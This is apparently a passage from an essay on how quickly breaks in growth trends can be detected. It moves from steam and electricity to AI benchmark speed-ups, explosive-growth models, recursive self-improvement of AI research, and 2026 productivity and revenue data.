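Economic historians have measured some of these delays. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth, with estimates starting shortly before Watt's patent of 1769.

| Period | Steam's contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
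| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth until 1830, and most of its contribution came after 1850, about eighty years after Watt's patent. Early engines burned so much coal that they were often no cheaper than water wheels. Even the peak contribution of 0.41 percentage points would take more than fifty years to stand out in the growth figures. Crafts instead estimated it from the number of engines in use and how much they saved. His estimates also weaken the claim that steam freed Britain from the limits of land around 1800, though coal burned for heat could still have done so.

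The economist Paul David gave a similar account of electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and reached half only around 1920. Most factories had one steam engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts, and owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, and David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration.

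David was partly answering the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s until about 1973, then by only about 1.5% a year until around 1995. Growth then returned to nearly 3% a year for about a decade.

Both changes were about 1.3 points, and the formula gives a wait of about five years for a change of that size. Economists took roughly that long. Edward Denison published *Accounting for Slower Economic Growth* in 1979 but could not explain most of the slowdown. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected by 1996 that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, but most economists were not persuaded until about 1999 or 2000. As late as 2000, Robert Gordon still doubted that the revival had spread far beyond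 the making of computers and other durable goods.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) compared economists' long-run forecasts in the two periods with a statistical rule that gradually updated its estimates from the figures available at the time. The rule matched the forecasts very well, which suggests that the economists were slow because the data were noisy, not because they were unusually stubborn. By the time most of them accepted that growth had risen, about half of the fast decade was over.

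### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also miss a change that has already begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that to use a new general purpose technology, firms need not only machines but also retrained staff, redesigned work, and new software and data. Statisticians record little of this additional investment as output.

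A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year it moves ten of them to redesigning how the others work, so it makes 90 units with the same 100 workers. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is producing just as much if we count the redesign. Later the ten return to production, and the new methods let all 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point, but the true improvement is 15%. A chart of the measured figures dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

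When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They inferred that investment largely from the amount by which firms' stock market values exceeded their recorded assets. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, so it would overstate hidden capital in a bubble.

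The J-curve makes turning points hard to spot. The theory predicts weak productivity figures in the early years of a technology that will transform the economy, but we would also see weak figures if the technology never had much effect. Unless the theory's supporters say in advance roughly when productivity should rise, no figures could count against it.

### How often technologies jump

A technology's performance often improves more steadily than an economy grows, so a break from its trend can be obvious immediately. From 2015 to 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched history for technologies that had improved abruptly, to help judge whether AI might do the same.

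AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes how its researchers looked for sudden jumps in progress. They gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each candidate they chose something measurable, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and found historical figures for it. They then calculated how fast it had been improving and converted each new record into years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention takes it to 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. Finally, the researchers judged whether the old trend had been clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

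In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked at 37 trends, or 38 by the count at the end of her post. She found ten events that clearly brought, all at once, progress that would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate.

Nuclear weapons had the most extreme effects. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nobody could have extrapolated this jump from earlier explosives, because it came from a physical process that scientists had only just discovered. Yet the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so even here, whether the trend changed abruptly depends on what is measured.

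In 1919, two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. That jump was equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. But aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, and were missing from the record of Atlantic crossings only because they could not yet fly the 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been just six years ahead of the trend for ships. Grace makes the same point about the long-range missile of 1957, and thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted that jump. Forecasters who watch only the record would be surprised by such jumps, but they might see them coming if they also followed a fast-improving rival technology and knew what was holding it back.

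Some of the ten jumps were followed by long periods without further growth. Egyptian builders raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 with five pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was so much larger than its predecessors that, by many measures, nobody built a bigger one for about forty years. How far ahead of its time the ship was depends heavily on the assumed trend. Measured against steady exponential growth, it was about 400 years ahead. But warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, like the ones Kremer and Roodman fitted to the world economy, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

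About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 1% per decade. Among fifty unrelated trends, the chance of at least one such jump within a decade is about 40%. These rates are probably too high for technology in general because AI Impacts, as it acknowledges, picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends it checked, chess program ratings and image recognition accuracy, had a jump of even ten years' progress.

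Changes in the speed of progress may matter more than jumps. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in speed, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, far warmer than the previous record. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster progress a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump in some AI ability would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

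A famous invention can change a trend's speed without a remarkable jump in output. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. But the jump in output around that time was not much bigger than those in neighbouring centuries, so a contemporary would have needed several decades of figures to notice the change.

### The speed-up in AI test results

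Researchers have already reported changes in the speed of AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, usually reported as the length of task the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR therefore reported a possible change of trend about a year after it would have begun.

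In January 2026, METR published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, using a revised set of tasks. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three rows are fits to the same set of results. The bottom row implies that AI will take ten months to go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours), while the top row implies 22 months. Starting the fit later leaves out old models that may no longer be relevant, but it also leaves fewer models to fit, so a couple of unusually good releases can change the slope. Someone who tries several starting dates and reports the steepest line will often find an acceleration that isn't there.

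Most of the apparent speed-up is probably real. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave a doubling time of roughly four months. Both are slower than 89 days but much faster than seven months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At these speeds, an error of that size equals only about a month of progress, so it hardly affects the evidence for a break.

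Epoch AI found a similar break with a different measure, an index that combines many tests on one scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about eight. The analysis used data up to December 2025, so Epoch reported the change about twenty months after it began. A later Epoch analysis, covering September 2024 to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. These later results are a useful check because nobody had seen them when Epoch chose April 2024 as the date of the break. They suggest that the faster pace has lasted, but not that it has increased again.

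These breaks took one or two years to detect, while most of the economic ones took decades, because the changes were very large relative to the noise. The next break may be harder to detect because fewer test tasks are still hard for new models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. If the speed of progress doubled or halved, the scores would therefore look much the same for a while.

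Researchers can write longer tasks, but paying people to attempt a task that takes weeks is expensive. Unless researchers also run old models on the new tasks, they don't know the earlier average rate of progress, so a change in speed takes longer to detect. An index like Epoch's partly avoids this problem by combining easy and hard tests so that new tests overlap with old ones, but it still needs tests hard enough for the most capable models.

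### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The economist Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, proposed several tests that use ordinary economic statistics to detect a change in the economy, which better AI test scores don't show. He was looking for growth that keeps accelerating because computers and software replace labour so thoroughly, and he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

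The tests come from a growth model with two inputs, labour and information capital (such as computers and software). The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when its relative price falls. If it is below 1, computing's share of spending shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and scarce labour holds growth back. If it is above 1, firms buy so much more computing that its share rises. A 10% improvement in capital's efficiency adds about 3% to output when capital earns 30% of income, and about 8% when it earns 80%. Firms then invest some of the extra output in more capital, which speeds up growth further.

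In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, capital becomes 10% more efficient every year and the number of workers stays the same. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then explodes after about 70 years. Wages also grow enormously, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

An approaching singularity should therefore leave traces before growth takes off. Nordhaus first looked for them in American data that ended around 2015.

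| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear; close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| The capital stock is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominating |
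| Productivity is speeding up in industries outside information technology | No |

The sixth test addresses the objection that statisticians undercount the value of digital products. If undercounting were the whole problem, industries that use computers would have shown faster productivity growth, but they did not.

The two dates are much weaker evidence than the yes-or-no results, because Nordhaus got them by assuming that capital's share would keep rising at its recent pace, while in his own model the important changes don't happen at a steady pace. The tests would also give no warning of a sudden advance in AI itself, such as machines that rapidly improve their own designs, since no such machines existed to affect the figures he used. They are best at detecting a transformation that spreads across the economy through ordinary investment.

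Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats such tests every month and grades the evidence by fixed rules, so nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the figures. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The researchers also caution that even positive results would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

The test of capital's share shows why such caution is sensible, because tariffs can affect the result. Workers received 52.9% of American nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Nordhaus's model predicts a fall in labour's share, but the rise in American tariffs also lowered the measured share. Haver Analytics points out that the bureau's measure of output includes customs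 duties, which go to the government and not to workers or owners. Haver's own series leaves such taxes out, and Haver writes of a dramatic fall caused by AI that "it hasn't happened yet".

### American productivity at the end of 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter.

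Later figures were weaker. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of only 0.2% in that fourth quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%. In the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, productivity growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025.

In the newest figures, published on 5 November 2026, US labour productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, which could be mistaken for a boom.

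| Period | Productivity growth per year (nonfarm business) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since 2019, which is fast compared with the 1.5% average for 2007–2019 but about average for the whole period since 1947. By the formula, even the 0.7-point gap with the slow years takes about 18 years to stand out, and less than seven have passed. If the true average were still 1.5%, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. If productivity keeps growing at 2.2%, the change from the 2007–2019 average would stand out in about 2038.

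Revisions add to the uncertainty. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. In November it raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), the government raised its estimate of economic growth in the third quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If that revision applies entirely to nonfarm businesses and their hours stay the same, productivity growth over the year will rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%. That rate would be good, but well within the range of normal years.

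Even a lasting rise in productivity growth might have little to do with AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that rising output led the acceleration of the 1990s from its first year, whereas falling hours have led the recent one, as they did in 2009. The bureau's August figures show hours rising by 0.4% in 2025, so "falling" may be too strong. But since 2019 hours have grown very slowly, and output has grown by about 2.5% a year, less than the roughly 3% CSIS gives for 1987 to 1995, before the 1990s boom. The period since 2019 also includes three years before the release of ChatGPT, when the pandemic was disrupting nearly every industry.

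AI's likely effect so far is also small compared with the noise. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people were using generative AI in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If it made those hours 20% more productive, which would be a large gain, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.1% higher. That is a little under half a percentage point a year over the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release, and a shift of that size would take about four decades to stand out from the noise.

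## Is AI another general purpose technology or the start of a new growth regime?

Productivity figures can't yet show whether AI has changed how fast the economy grows, so economists also judge it by the kind of technology it is. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones writes that AI is in one sense the latest general purpose technology, and should at least continue the transformation of the past century. But he adds that it may be different from all the others because it automates intelligence.

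### Two dozen technologies and two new regimes

*Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general purpose technologies spanning roughly the past ten thousand years, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Over that period the growth regime changed twice, first with farming and then with industry, or three times if we count the intermediate regime that Hanson's simplest model starts in 1730. Most of the 24, including writing, the wheel, printing and the computer, did not start a new regime.

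The table includes two changes of regime. Its last column covers the case where we then learn something about AI that is ten times as likely to be true of a technology that starts a new regime as of one that doesn't.

| What we compare AI with | Cases that began a new regime | Starting chance | Chance after the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any period of twenty years | 2 in 500 | 0.4% | 4% |
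| General purpose technologies, crediting only plants and steam | 2 in 24 | 8% | 48% |
| The same, also crediting domestic animals and the factory system | 4 in 24 | 17% | 67% |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree on the chance of a new regime, with one putting it at 4% and the other at 67%. The first row is the least relevant, because it gives the chance that anything starts a new regime in a given twenty years and uses nothing we know about AI. The other rows give nanotechnology and the domestication of plants equal weight as guides to AI, and they depend on a disputed list. Scholars who recognise only three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, one of them steam, would start from a chance of one in three.

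A technology can also remake daily life without changing the growth rate. R Street, an American think tank, imagines two people in the United States who each lived 80 years. Thomas was born in 1865 on a Georgia farm where mules pulled the plough, and died in a world with electric light, aeroplanes and atomic bombs. Mary was born in 1945 and lived to see the internet, but she had known cars, high schools and large corporations all her life. American output per head grew by about 2% a year through both lifetimes. AI could change our lives as much as electricity and cars changed Thomas's while growth stays at about 2%.

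We can't learn much more from base rates, so the question becomes whether AI, unlike electricity and computers, has some property that could change the growth rate.

### Labour that can be copied

Those who expect AI to start a new growth regime do so because it could do the work of people. Companies can build more machines whenever it is profitable, but the supply of workers is limited, and people take years to learn advanced skills. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* points out that AI would remove both limits, since a trained AI system can be duplicated in seconds. The essay also describes predictions of massive change in the next few years as unrealistic.

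Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined how advanced AI could affect growth. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economic history was a reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. If AI can do research and other work as well as people can, extra output can pay for more AI systems, which would restart the feedback loop between output and ideas that ended when birth rates fell. The AI workforce could also grow much faster than a human one, because building computers takes far less time than raising children.

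Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Most economists would have said no, judging by the best survey he could find. Respondents' average estimate for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth figures only from 1900 onwards and didn't mention advanced AI. In Roodman's longer series, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A rise to 30% would break with the past century, but it would be the third tenfold rise in the series.

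Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because without AI capable of driving such growth, the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the argument. One of their models assumes that technology stands still and firms simply build digital workers, each as productive as an average American. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if:

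c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost in dollars of building one digital worker, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a digital worker. At $30,000, the economy would have to invest 32% of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to invest all of it. The $15,000 figure is uncertain because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much computation a brain does. It also assumes that the software is as efficient as a brain.

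Their other main model adds research. Suppose an economy doubles its machines and digital workers, and also doubles its research effort. Call the doublings of output that come from the extra machines and workers β, and the doublings of technology that come from the extra research r. Growth keeps accelerating if:

β + r > 1

A second copy of every factory and worker should double output, so β is about 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, based on a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that measured how much harder new ideas have become to find. With that value, doubling research effort improves technology by 25%, and doubling all inputs, including research, multiplies output by 2.5. Scarce land or energy would lower β, but growth would still accelerate as long as β stayed above 0.68.

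Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They report that Davidson had given explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

A similar loop could run inside AI companies long before digital workers did most other jobs. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and the company buys no new computers. If the researchers make their software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of research effort eventually yields more than one doubling of efficiency.

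This table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the top row, progress slows down even though AI has fully automated its own research. The British mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months.

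The bottom row can't happen exactly as written, because a company needs time to train and test each new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can't become infinite in finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each loop always took at least three months, for example, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

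Extra output can strengthen the loop by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this effect with the gains from fields of research improving one another. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of such models, consider automated production the more important step, because machines that could make more machines would greatly raise growth on their own, while automated research might not.

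These models rest on rough measurements of how much harder ideas are getting to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* warns that people who study AI may rely too much on one family of growth models, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, happens to be interested in AI. In another account, ideas may get harder to find for each existing product, but entrepreneurs can switch to new products that are still easy to improve. Bloom's evidence fits both accounts.

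### Why AI might spread like electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, a category that for them includes electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A new model may take months to build, but a hospital may need years to test a product based on it, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electric motors did.

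In later essays they have warned against measuring AI's spread by the number of people who use it, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI both count as users.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put a number on the near future in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He multiplied three figures:

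- AI could affect about 20% of the work people do.
- Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that work within ten years.
- Doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. A 14% saving on that 4.6% raises productivity by about 0.66%. Two of these figures have obvious weaknesses, since the 14% came from experiments with early chatbots and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu also left out new scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years, while those who expect a new growth regime think AI's effect on research matters most.

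However, even much more generous assumptions give ordinary growth. If AI could affect 40% of work, firms automated half of that and costs fell by 30%, productivity would rise by 6% over the decade. This is nine times Acemoglu's estimate, but it adds only about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. For explosive growth, AI would also have to speed up the research that improves technology or multiply the number of workers, and this calculation includes neither effect.

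### Jones's weak links

Even research and production by AI could run into bottlenecks. Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose builders need 100 days to put up a house, and spend two of them drawing plans. If AI draws the plans instantly, the house still takes 98 days, so the builders can put up only 2% more houses. The gain grows very slowly at first as AI takes over more of the work.

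| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Jones argues that growth won't accelerate until machines do the vast majority of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied past automation in important American industries and found that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation raises output mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines, and the tasks left to people then limit how fast output grows.

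The forecasts from this work vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses it to forecast that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040, adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and that a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. In Jones's fastest scenario, where all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones expects. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) sides with Jones, who accepts that AI itself will keep improving very fast.

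### How each side answers the other

Weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. In the table, increasing the share of work AI does from 90% to 99% raises output tenfold, far more than automating the first 50% does. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation moves through the remaining tasks fast enough. The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how quickly AI will take over the last and hardest tasks. Neither side can settle this with past data, because no technology has come close to doing 90% of people's work.

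Optimists about growth reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow organisations by arguing that AI companies can move quickly, because their engineers can start using a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle to explosive growth, but think it would have to be worldwide and lasting to prevent it, because any country that allowed digital workers would gain so much.

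Second Thoughts goes further and suggests that AI could eventually avoid such obstacles. It imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and doubling their numbers every year. They reach ten million after ten years, and ten trillion after another ten years of doubling every six months. Building permits and job losses don't slow them down, because Ceres has neither. The example shows how powerful copying is, but it assumes that the robots can already mine, manufacture and repair everything without human help, which sceptics doubt.

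AI companies may also speed up their own research without doing much for the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the "narrow" abilities that help improve AI software from the "broad" ones that other industries need. A program can quickly measure whether a change makes software run faster, so AI systems can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Nobody can check a business strategy or a new treatment as quickly. So AI might make great progress in mathematics and software while advancing slowly in messier work.

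Even narrow progress could stall. If a piece of software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI research can at most double that efficiency. An AI that is good at only some parts of the research may also produce a burst of progress that ends when the other parts become bottlenecks.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI surpassing people within a few years. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems much more capable and flexible than today's. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The choice of reference class is therefore partly a question of timing, since AI could be an ordinary general purpose technology first and start a new growth regime later.

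### What AI companies reported in 2026

The most direct evidence about AI's effect on research comes from the companies that sell it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

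Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up in progress, even though a jump from 1% to 26% in six months sounds like the start of a new regime. Jones's argument explains how both can be true. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now take none, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

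Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI is from speeding up its own progress. They measure ability on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Their calculation has three parts:

- Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a doubling of effort yields about one doubling of efficiency.
- Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
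- Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration, which works out at roughly 15% more effort per point.

To estimate the actual gain per point, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach 15%, the staff would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

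The average of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount, since experiments also need computers. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would average about 4% per point.

But recent gains may be larger than the average. If staff had become 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, then reached four times their original productivity over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One recent estimate is that efficiency across the whole process of building AI has been rising tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and even the 9% average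 would exceed it. But effort has probably grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The estimate therefore doesn't show that AI companies are safely below the threshold. Two of the researchers behind it call it "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also ask AI companies to publish more data, such as their spending on running AI for research.

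Some people at AI companies expect the remaining human work in AI research to disappear soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in the technology. Even if AI does automate its own research, progress could still follow any row of the table of doubling times.

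### Customers and revenue

AI has spread at a more ordinary pace outside the AI companies. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about 2031, a faster spread than that of electric motors through factories. But a firm can count as using AI when a few employees write emails with it.

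Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. These answers are also self-reported, and executives may not notice small gains.

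Revenue growth supports the view that something unusual is happening. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. In September Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Neither figure has been publicly audited, but together they come to about $135 billion a year, more than four times the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

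This revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 1% of world output in about two years and approach 9% in four. So within a few years, either revenue growth must slow sharply or AI must become one of the world's largest industries. Even if AI became that large, it wouldn't prove that a new growth regime had begun, because customers might be spending money on AI that they used to spend on other things.

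### Observations that would favour each view

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes several tests for telling a continuation of past trends from a break. One is whether simple trends keep predicting AI's performance, which would count as continuity. But this test could mislead, because AI could improve smoothly until it can do the last few tasks that hold back growth. Another is whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. That would be strong evidence of a break, but it might come too late to be useful.

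Some other measurements could distinguish the two views earlier.

| What to watch | Favours a new growth regime | Favours an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort per point on Epoch's index | Rises above about 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Speed of AI progress as AI does more of the research | Rises even when computing power grows no faster | Stays near 14 or 15 points a year |
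| Revenue of AI companies | Keeps tripling after passing 1% of world output | Slows well before that |
| Use of AI in other industries | AI does whole jobs, including physical ones | AI mostly helps existing staff |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise by several points with no other clear cause | Stay near their recent range |

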